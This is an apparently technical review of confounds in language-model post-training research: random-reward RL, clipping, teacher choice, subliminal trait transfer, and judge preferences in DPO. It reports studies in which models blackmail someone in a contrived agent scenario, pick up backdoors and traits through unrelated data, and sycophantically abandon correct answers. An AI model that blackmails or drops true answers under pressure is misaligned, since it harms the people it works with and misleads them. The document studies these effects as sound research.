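Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation, that training strengthens a useful strategy the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers to MATH-500. It could not run the code and made up the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, and answers without it 28.0 percent. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 for the second figure, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall score of 49.4.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 percent.

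A correlation like this could arise if the model used code mainly on easy problems, so the researchers changed the habit directly by making each model begin its answer with a statement that it would use Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, about 70 percent of the gain from random rewards. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B dropped by 19.4 points because it writes code often but badly. Most of its improvement in training came from problems on which it stopped writing code.

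The habit of writing Python is therefore only one cause of Qwen2.5-Math's higher scores. When the researchers withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, as expected, but the reward for incorrect answers still raised MATH-500 scores by as much as before. The researchers suggest that training may also reduce faults such as repetition.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code is also hard to separate from memorization. The model stopped using code when the researchers retold a benchmark problem with a different story, so the habit may be tied to problems it knows. The researchers conjecture that it saw many solutions with code in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers instead of using general reasoning.

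### Whether clipping supplies the push

Neither memory nor a coding habit explains why random rewards would strengthen the right behaviour. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which makes the effects of reward and penalty asymmetric. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, positive advantages no longer affect it, but negative ones still lower it. Below the lower limit, only positive advantages have an effect.

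Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a token with probability 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push the token up. For a token with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping can act in both directions. Clipping therefore biases the model towards whatever it was already likely to write, which in Qwen's case could be code, a memorized answer or both.

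When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain over 650 steps, although individual runs varied widely and some improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper. In the abstract revised in February 2026, they attribute the gains from random rewards to the clipping bias and say these do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

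Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, obtained nearly the opposite result with the same model, training data and main settings. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculate that for these settings the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping, and they consider that correction too small to teach the model anything.

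Size alone doesn't settle the matter, because a large signal that averages to zero can matter less over hundreds of steps than a small one that always points the same way. The contradictory runs are a more serious problem for the clipping account. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) also reports large gains with clipping disabled, but its reward carries information because it depends on an answer's format and length. The result shows that a reward that ignores correctness can work without clipping, but it doesn't show whether a random reward can. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models, and calls the question open.

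### Model strength and fit with the task

Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models can tolerate bad rewards. If n of G completions are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct ones a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, ignoring the division by the standard deviation. With 16 completions, that total is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards reduce the total by this same amount on average, so a model that is nearly always right loses little.

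This explains why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why they improve. Since the average loss equals the whole advantage, the average push towards correct answers is zero for both strong and weak models. The formula is also symmetric, so it gives the same small loss when only 2 of 16 completions are correct. The paper also shows how the errors divide between wrongly rewarded and wrongly penalized answers, but that doesn't create a net push either.

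Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than their formula. They used random rewards to train a Llama model of 8 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek R1. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping. The effect therefore isn't confined to Qwen, but the result doesn't rule out memorization, because both the base Llama and R1 show contamination on MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. R1 is also an assistant, so in this one experiment an existing assistant did help shape the starting model, and the gain might depend on what the model learned from R1's answers.

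Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, offer a better test of whether random rewards can work without memorized problems. They measure how well a model fits a task by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets 2 of 16 answers right has a pass@1 of 12.5 percent and a pass@8 of 77 percent. Pass@k can therefore reveal an ability that the model seldom shows in a single attempt.

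Their clearest case is the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any truncated problem word for word, but both had a high pass@k. The table compares Operation with MATH-500 and with BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks that the researchers rate as a weak fit for both models.

| Model and test | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards | Correct minus random |
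|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BBH | 38.6 | 32.1 | 49.1 | 17.0 |

Random rewards helped both models on Operation and hurt both on BBH. Random rewards can therefore help a model that hasn't memorized the test items, unless these models had seen paraphrases that the completion test missed. Fit is a useful but imperfect predictor of when random rewards help. On SynLogic, another task with weak fit, they still raised Qwen's score from 1.5 to 10.2. Fit also doesn't explain why random rewards help.

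The last column shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Correct rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 30.2 points over the untrained model and Llama's by 6.1, but the two models' gains over random rewards were nearly equal. On this test, most of Qwen's apparent advantage came from its response to being trained at all, and little from the information in the rewards. The gains don't converge this way on the other two tests, so this isn't a general rule.

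### The effect of midtraining

All these comparisons are between models that differ in many ways. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare two checkpoints of one model, OLMo 2 7B, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. One comes from the end of its main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other from only 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They trained each checkpoint 16 times per source of completions, using the same stored completions and the same random rewards for both, and tested it on synthetic arithmetic problems.

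When both checkpoints were trained on completions written by the earlier one, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the midtrained one gained 4.5. When both were trained on completions written by the midtrained checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the midtrained one gained 13.7. Completion quality and lucky rewards can't explain the difference, because both checkpoints got the same completions and rewards each time, so a small amount of midtraining had changed how the model responds to the same training.

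In a second experiment, the researchers used a checkpoint from 50 billion tokens into midtraining and replaced each training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on the arithmetic test. When they removed the instruction too, every score they recorded stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The prompts contained no problem the model could have remembered, so training must have strengthened something more general, such as the habit of working through a calculation and stating the answer in the right form.

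The largest numbers warrant caution because they come from the best runs. With the earlier checkpoint's completions, the midtrained model reached 80.0 percent in one run, but the average gain over all 16 runs was 4.5 points. Mao and colleagues define a model's "reachability" as the highest average performance an allowed training procedure can attain, so their best runs overstate it. Selecting the best runs and using a different test may also explain why Mao and colleagues found large gains in OLMo 2 where Shao and colleagues found almost none.

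The experiment doesn't show which part of the midtraining data is responsible, because the two checkpoints differ by OLMo 2's entire midtraining mix. That mix combines instruction data with other selected, task-focused text.

### What Olmo 3 RL-Zero can rule out

Researchers can't trace a Qwen model's behavior to its source because the training data is secret. Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 RL-Zero to avoid this problem. They applied RLVR to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, without SFT or preference training first, in four settings: mathematics, code, precise instruction following and a general mix. They released the prompts, the training code, and the base model's data and intermediate checkpoints. They also removed prompts that overlapped with the pretraining or midtraining data. As a negative control, they trained with random rewards, which produced no gain.

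A researcher can therefore rule out, as far as the overlap search is reliable, that the model had already seen the RLVR problems. Because the corpus is open, researchers can also search it for the problems in any new test set, instead of inferring its contents from what the model can complete. They can run the same RLVR from checkpoints before and after midtraining, or change one ingredient and repeat midtraining. Midtraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about a day and a half on 1,024 GPUs, which costs roughly $74,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. They also provide a 10-billion-token version of the mix for cheaper tests.

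The random-reward control is weaker evidence than the search. Llama-3.1-8B can complete the text of 17.8 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 80 percent, yet its Instruct version got worse when trained with random rewards. A model can therefore have memorized some test items and still not improve with random rewards. Results with OLMo 2 also varied so much between runs that a few runs with no change would not rule out an effect.

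Olmo 3 RL-Zero doesn't rule out contamination by assistants, because its base model has trained on other models' reasoning traces. Those traces open with "Okay", and RLVR could produce a large gain just by teaching the model to use that opening, which Wang and colleagues added by hand. In a study of whether reinforcement learning can create step-by-step reasoning, this would be contamination by assistants in the full sense. Starting from a checkpoint before midtraining would avoid those traces. Results from OLMo 2 suggest that this is feasible, since Mao and colleagues found that correct rewards barely helped its early checkpoints but improved those from late in pretraining, before midtraining had begun.

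## Choosing who writes the training examples

After choosing a base model, researchers still have to decide who writes the answers it will learn from in SFT. Most use an existing assistant because it is quick and cheap. The model then learns more than the task from this teacher. It can pick up the teacher's style, way of refusing, and values, the name of the teacher's developer, and sometimes a fault that nobody had noticed. If a study uses only one teacher, all of these traits look like effects of SFT itself.

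*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early criticism of imitation, found that open models trained to imitate proprietary ones improved in style, persona and following instructions, but fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble seeing these gaps. The paper concluded that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's persona without expensive annotation. In post-training experiments, a teacher model's manner transfers easily, and human raters may mistake it for ability.

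The finding about ability holds up less well now that teachers write out long reasoning and students learn from it. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 69.6 on AIME 2024 after SFT on completions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. Its midtraining had also included reasoning traces, so the score isn't due to SFT alone. SFT for the Instruct version started from the Think model but used direct answers, and the score after it was 6.7. The prompts differed as well, so this isn't a clean comparison of teachers. Even so, the score probably dropped because the model learned from its new examples to stop working problems out at length, since it is unlikely to have forgotten that much mathematics.

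### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait from examples that have nothing to do with it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. The teacher gets a system prompt telling it to love cats and think about them all the time, and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every completion that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, it then names the cat more often than it did before training.

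Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers have since passed on capabilities and backdoors in this way, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often also becomes more likely to express related traits, so a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss part of what the student learned.

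Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize the original explanation, which depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. A first-order calculation gives the idea. Let both start from parameters θ₀, and let the teacher's trait be a small change Δ_T to them. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs at θ₀, the teacher's outputs on any input differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. One gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student by

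Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ_T

and therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

To first order, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. This is no longer guaranteed if the student starts from different weights from the teacher, because the student's own derivatives replace Jᵀ and the output difference includes every other difference between the two models.

Tang and colleagues have good evidence that transfer doesn't require shared initialization. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between independently initialized models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared initialization is required. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment on small base models, including several versions of Pythia-160M that differ in initialization or in the order of their pretraining data. For each pairing they counted the students that named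 the target animal with a higher probability than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore does not require shared weights, but it is much stronger with them. It also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, with a median gain of 2.5 points among the 14 percent of students that scored above every control. The models were small, the traits tested were mostly preferences for animals, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after enough training to damage the students' general language ability.

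The advantage of shared weights did not appear consistently in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than the number experiment, because the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. Tang and colleagues also tested a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Excluding animal names from it sharply reduced transfer, but did not eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model. A filter that checks only the text would miss this channel, which matters because developers increasingly use on-policy distillation in post-training.

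Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes of the add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. Their conclusion is too broad, because Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M when training all the weights, but it may hold for the models that Nief and colleagues tested.

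Nief and colleagues' results on context matter more in practice. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. Under the same system prompt, the student later named the wolf in 97.9 percent of its answers. Under Qwen's default prompt, it did so in only 0.9 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model. They reasonably read this as a sign that the effect is fragile, but it also means that an evaluation with a system prompt not used in training could miss a preference the student has acquired.

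Shuffling the numbers does not reliably remove the effect either. It largely did so in earlier experiments on instruction-tuned models, but Tang and colleagues went further and replaced every number with an independent draw from the teacher's number frequencies. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original preference, and OLMo students acquired 5 to 36 percent.

### Swapping the teacher instead of filtering its answers

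Developers who find an unwanted trait in a finished model often go back to the SFT data, delete the completions that show it, and train again. In an informal update from 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind reports that this works surprisingly badly, and tries to find out why. The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT:

- Negative emotion. A tester repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a judge model rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
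- Date confusion. The model summarizes documents dated 2026, and the score is the share of 800 prompts on which it doubts that the year really is 2026.
- Blackmail. The model works as an agent in a highly contrived scenario where it has an opportunity to blackmail someone.

Several explanations were possible. Mild examples of the trait might survive the filter and generalize. The trait might pass subliminally. The model might infer from all its examples what sort of assistant it should be, as in the persona selection model, and add the trait because it fits. The prompts could cause the trait no matter who answers them, or pretraining could have fixed it so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

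To separate these, the team used a second pipeline, Olmo 3, whose model did not show the traits after SFT. They drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on them four times, each time with completions from a different source. One set was the original Olmo completions, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three sets, with one attempt per prompt.

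Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the completions, but not with the Olmo data. Both runs used the same base model and prompts, so those can't explain the difference. The completions differed in more than authorship, however, because Ettinger and colleagues had filtered mentions of date cutoffs out of the Olmo data, which could matter for date confusion in particular. The Kimi and GLM runs are valuable because their completions had not gone through Olmo's filters, and the students' scores still moved toward their teachers' scores.

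Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and after that it hardly depended on the teacher. Something in Gemini's SFT prompts, or in the completions to them, seems to have been responsible. Pretraining also played a part, since the Olmo base model showed clearly less negative emotion than the Gemini base model after training on Olmo data. A developer would have learned little about how to fix this trait by swapping the teacher.

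#### Why dropping examples failed

The team then mixed completions from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Olmo data in one training set. With random mixing, date confusion rose smoothly as Gemini's share increased. The blackmail results were noisier, and it seemed to take fewer Gemini completions to produce blackmail.

The team also tried more targeted mixes, based on groups of prompts they guessed might matter. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's completion mentioned a date. The student showed date confusion when it trained on Gemini's completions for only those 734 prompts and Olmo's for the rest, but not when the two sources were swapped. The same pattern held for blackmail with the 540 prompts where either completion involved roleplay. But when the team dropped these prompts and kept Gemini's completions for the rest, the traits hardly changed.

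So the student could learn the trait without its most obvious examples, or any examples on those topics. Swapping the answers probably teaches the student something else to do when a date comes up, whereas deleting them teaches it nothing about dates and leaves it to generalize from Gemini's other 9,266 answers. The team can't tell whether the student does this by adopting a persona or by learning from milder forms of the same behaviour.

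Developers already use both filtering and added examples to teach identity. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out other developers' names and included 290 prompts about Olmo's identity among the roughly 2.3 million for the Think model. If identity works like date confusion, the 290 prompts may have helped more than the filter.

The explanation for blackmail is weaker than the one for date confusion. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay, but nearly every group of prompts the team tried affected how often blackmail occurred. One group consisted of 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1 percent of the total, that one of the models had refused. Using Gemini's answers for just those prompts made blackmail more frequent. Roleplay may be only one of many causes.

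#### What this implies about subliminal learning

The team counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initializations. Tang and colleagues' work weakens that argument by showing that transfer can happen between different models. But the transfer was small in their number experiments, and it would be odd for such a weak effect to pass on the trait at close to full strength. The students also differed from their teachers, showing less date confusion and more blackmail. Finally, the swaps show that the subject matter of the examples affects the result, which can't be true of random numbers because they have no subject matter.

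Even after the team removed the prompts that contained dates, the student learned date confusion from completions that never mentioned one. This loosely resembles subliminal learning, because the data doesn't display the trait. But a hidden statistical signal isn't needed to explain it, since ordinary prose can express a disposition in many ways that a filter for dates won't catch. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural language.

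#### Whether Olmo was a fair control

The method assumes that the second pipeline produces a model without the trait. Olmo met that condition for blackmail, but perhaps only because it wasn't capable enough. After SFT it almost never recognized in its reasoning that it had an opportunity to blackmail anyone. It helps to split the score:

P(blackmail) = P(recognizes the opportunity) × P(blackmails, given that it does)

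Olmo's score is near zero because it almost never recognized the opportunity for blackmail, so we don't know how often it would blackmail if it did. The Gemini base model trained on Olmo data provides stronger evidence. It recognized the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Gemini students, but had the lowest rate of blackmail when it did, which points to a change in propensity.

### A procedure for tracing a trait to the teacher

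The DeepMind experiment gives a procedure that works for most traits a team can score automatically. The details below add some precautions to it.

1. Pick the trait and a second SFT dataset whose model lacks it. Check that this model could show the trait if it were inclined to, for example by scoring recognition and action separately.
2. Fix the base model, the training settings and a random sample of prompts from the second dataset. Have at least three teachers from different developers answer every prompt, with the same sampling settings and filters, and make one of them a relative of the model with the trait.
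3. Score the teachers themselves. A student can't be said to follow its teacher if nobody knows where the teacher stands.
4. Train one student per teacher, with several random seeds, and evaluate each under the system prompt used in training and at least one other.
5. If the trait follows the teacher, train on random mixes of two teachers' completions to see how it grows with the share of each.
6. Select groups of prompts that might carry the trait. For each group, swap the completions in one run and drop the prompts in another, once with each teacher supplying the rest.

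The student runs in step 4, together with a run on the original pipeline, narrow down the source:

| Result | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The trait changes with the teacher while the prompts stay the same | Completions |
| The trait changes with the prompts, whoever answers them | Prompts |
| The trait persists with other prompts and other teachers | Pretraining, possibly because neither set of prompts settles the behaviour |

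Step 5 supplies the baseline for step 6. If the trait grew in proportion to the share p of completions from teacher B, the expected score would be

Y(p) = (1 − p) Y_A + p Y_B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that date confusion is 5 percent with teacher A and 65 percent with teacher B. Using B for 734 of 10,000 prompts should then give about 9.4 percent. A result of 50 percent would mean that those prompts have an effect far out of proportion to their number. For four teachers, three random mixes and two groups of prompts, the procedure takes 15 training runs per seed.

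Teams that can't do this can still learn from it that deleting the objectionable answers doesn't make a dataset clean, because the same teacher wrote the answers that remain. Researchers have to replace a teacher to find out whether it matters.

### Who wrote the answers in Dolci-Instruct

Replacing a teacher requires knowing who it was, and the name of a dataset seldom tells. Dolci-Instruct, the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct, has about 2.15 million prompts. Ettinger and colleagues identify the authors of several parts:

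| Part of the data | Examples | Author of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use with simulated tools | 200,000 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 |
| Tool use for questions about scientific papers | 22,600 | An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini |
| Tool use for web search | 6,600 | A GPT-5 agent |
| Science questions from OpenThoughts3 | 99,268 | QwQ-32B, with its reasoning removed |
| Flan | 89,981 | Templates around benchmark items |

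In the simulated part, the GPT models wrote all the user requests, tool replies and assistant messages. Separately, GPT-4.1 wrote replacements for older GPT completions. For most of the remaining data, the published breakdown lists where the prompts came from but not who answered them. To find that out, an auditor has to trace each set to the project that supplied it, such as Tülu 3, an earlier post-training effort from the same institute.

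Olmo's data therefore contains writing by at least five other models, four of them from OpenAI. In the preference data, GPT-4o wrote some of the preferred answers in longer conversations, in addition to those by Qwen3 32B. A researcher who uses the dataset as a neutral baseline is comparing one set of assistants with another, though this doesn't make the dataset bad.

Those teachers' answers can include some of their own training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn and sampled a million continuations. These markers normally appear only in post-training, so the researchers expected the model to produce text similar to its post-training data. They turned each output and each of the 939,000 SFT examples into a vector that represents its meaning, and looked for the closest match.

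Many outputs were nearly identical to real training examples. One reproduced an arithmetic question and its solution but changed the incorrect answer choices. Its similarity to the original was 0.986 by meaning and 0.699 by spelling, so a conventional test that compares spelling with a threshold of 0.9 would have missed it. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by spelling undercounts such cases at least tenfold. They also trained a base model on extracted data and recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. They conclude that anyone who distills a model is partly training on that model's own dataset.

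The test doesn't measure how large that part is in practice. In ordinary distillation the researcher supplies the prompts, so the teacher has less opportunity to recite. Many SFT examples are also variations on a template, so a model that had learned the template could produce something close to an example without having memorized it. The researchers chose their threshold of 0.95 by inspection. The test is still useful for auditing. If a team wants to use an open chat model as its teacher, and the model's developer has published no SFT data, a few thousand samples drawn this way may give a fair idea of what the model learned from.

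### When an assistant proposes both the method and the data

Assistants have recently begun to design experiments too. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that try to train faults such as sycophancy, deception and social bias out of other models. Each agent reads the literature, writes a program that builds the training data and trains the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, receives a score and tries again. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

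The researchers wanted the gains to come from the methods, not from copying a better model. A monitor therefore rejected any program that distilled data from the agent or another frontier model, generated data with a larger model, or used benchmark data. Of the 1,601 methods, 74 percent drew on answers that the target model had written itself. That rules out the crudest form of contamination, where Claude writes good answers and the target copies them.

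Assistants still influence the training examples in two ways. The targets are finished chat models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, including Olmo 3 7B Instruct, so their own answers reflect whatever they learned from earlier teacher models. The agents also write fixed text into the training data. In the best method against deception, the target learns to correct a false statement with a standard opening, worded by Claude and supplied by the agent's program, followed by the target's own answer. Adding a few such phrases is far from wholesale distillation.

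Using the target as its own teacher recreates the conditions for subliminal learning, since teacher and student share all their weights. The best human proposal against deception had the target answer questions under an instruction to be honest, then trained it on those answers without the instruction. The number experiments have the same structure, with a preference for cats in place of honesty. The deception proposal intends for honesty to transfer. But if the instruction also makes the model blunter or more cautious, those traits will transfer too, and a team that only scores honesty won't notice.

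The main experiment doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. Each leaderboard entry is a package of training objective, data and settings, and the agents keep whichever package scores best, so m and d in the definition by comparison change together. The comparison with 28 human researchers has the same problem, because their ideas were also packages. Against deception, the best human idea and the best agent's method both used ordinary next-word training on the target's own answers and changed only the attention layers. Any difference between their scores is probably due more to how the data was built than to the objective.

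Chen and colleagues report two attempts to vary one thing at a time. In the first, they restricted the objective or the data in a single run and concluded that the objective matters more. One run is weak evidence for that conclusion, which also fits poorly with the example of deception. In the second, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset had around 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources. With that dataset, the checkpoint reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

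Because the training method was constant, the differences in results among those 50 datasets come from the data, apart from noise and the advantage of picking the best of many. The experiment can't show that the training method contributed nothing, or that the same data would work on a model with a different training history. The checkpoint had already gone through supervised training with data relevant to alignment, so the 2,400 examples may have strengthened behaviour it had learned earlier.

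A small factorial design would answer the question directly. Take the winning method's objective m1 and data d1, and a rival's m2 and d2, train all four combinations, and compute

I = Y(m1, d1) − Y(m1, d2) − Y(m2, d1) + Y(m2, d2)

If I is close to zero, the effects of objective and data add up, and the improvement can be divided between them. If it is large, the winning objective works only with a certain kind of data, and a ranking of methods means little unless it specifies the data. If the objectives are SFT and DPO, SFT can use the better answer from each pair, as in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison. At half an hour per run, four combinations with three seeds each would take six hours of training on one GPU.

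## Choosing who labels and judges the answers

A team can keep every teacher out of its training data, have the student write all the answers, and still train the student on an assistant's preferences. Preference training needs a judge to decide which of two answers is better, and the judge is usually another model. The student is trained only on which answer won, not on any text from the judge, but over many thousands of pairs this can be enough to pass on the judge's preferences.

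### What one label does

DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref. For a prompt with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe β times each log-ratio as the answer's implicit reward.

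Suppose the student writes two answers to a question about back pain. Answer A is short and has a log-probability of −40. Answer B has headings and a warning to see a doctor, and has a log-probability of −42. The judge prefers B, and β is 0.1. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some updates, B has risen to −39 and A has fallen to −44. The log-ratios are now +3 for B and −4 for A, the term inside σ is 0.7, and the loss is 0.403. B was about a seventh as likely as A and is now 148 times as likely. The loss would be the same if B had fallen to −43 and A to −48, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios.

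If the judge had preferred A, the first update would have been equally large in the opposite direction. The label doesn't record whether B won because of its content, its headings or its warning. Over a whole dataset, the effects of features that go with winning add up, and the rest tend to cancel out. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard result that the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. If a judge's taste for headings adds 0.2 to the reward and β is 0.1, the probability of an answer with headings, relative to an equally good one without them, rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

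### Evidence that a judge's taste reaches the student

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compares the brands that language models name with the brands they recommend. Models name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but pick Brooks when asked to recommend some and choose one. Across 102 models, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of 42 product categories.

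Parikh then measured how three open models chose between the two brands after each stage of training. SFT changed the probability of choosing the recommended brand by at most 6 points. DPO raised it by 24 points in Olmo 3 7B, 16 in Olmo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tülu 3 8B. The preference data contains almost nothing that would teach this preference. In a search of Olmo 3's 260,000 pairs, the chosen answer named the recommended brand three times and the rejected answer named it once.

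The evidence that the taste came from the judge is weaker. GPT-4o rated all the answers for Tülu 3. Where GPT-4o's favourite brand differed from the base model's, DPO moved the student 8 points toward GPT-4o's (90 percent interval 2 to 14). Parikh used a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. The shift could also come from the 22 models that wrote the answers, since assistants largely share these tastes. Relabeling the same answers with a different judge would separate the two explanations.

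*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) avoids this problem because its students write only invented syllables or numbers. The judge, usually the student's own base model given a preference for one animal, scores each text, and the student trains on those scores. In 17 of 48 experiments, the student moved detectably toward the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred another animal. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by several percent. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a biased judge's labels had a similar effect in DPO, though it was clearer for some animals than others.

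Both studies used the probability that the judge assigned to a text, so they don't show how strong the effect is with ordinary judges, which give written verdicts. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. An unrelated judge may therefore prevent this hidden transfer, but it can still reward visible features such as headings or warnings.

### Olmo 3's pairs without a judge

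Nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs were labeled without a judge. In these pairs, Qwen3 32B's answer was always marked as better than Qwen3 0.6B's. This method, called delta learning, trains a model on the difference between a stronger and a weaker model's answers, and neither answer has to be good.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by counting bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 per answer before training.

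| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT made the model more like the examples, while DPO moved it far beyond them in whichever direction the labels marked as better. The same principle worked for general ability when Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3's SFT model on pairs of answers from two small models, each with at most 3 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the official Tülu 3, which relied on GPT-4o's ratings.

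A model trained on such pairs learns how a large Qwen3 model differs from a small one. Nobody compared the answers, so it learns human preferences only indirectly, and only if they shaped the large model more than the small one. It also learns any fault that grows with model size.

Blank and colleagues found one such fault in Olmo 3 7B. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, objected to each answer in one of 11 ways, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after DPO. Qwen3 32B switches 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training only on pairs of answers from these two Qwen3 models raised Olmo's rate to 35 percent, while training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6 percent. Both runs used the same prompts, answers and loss, so the direction of the labels must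 explain the difference.

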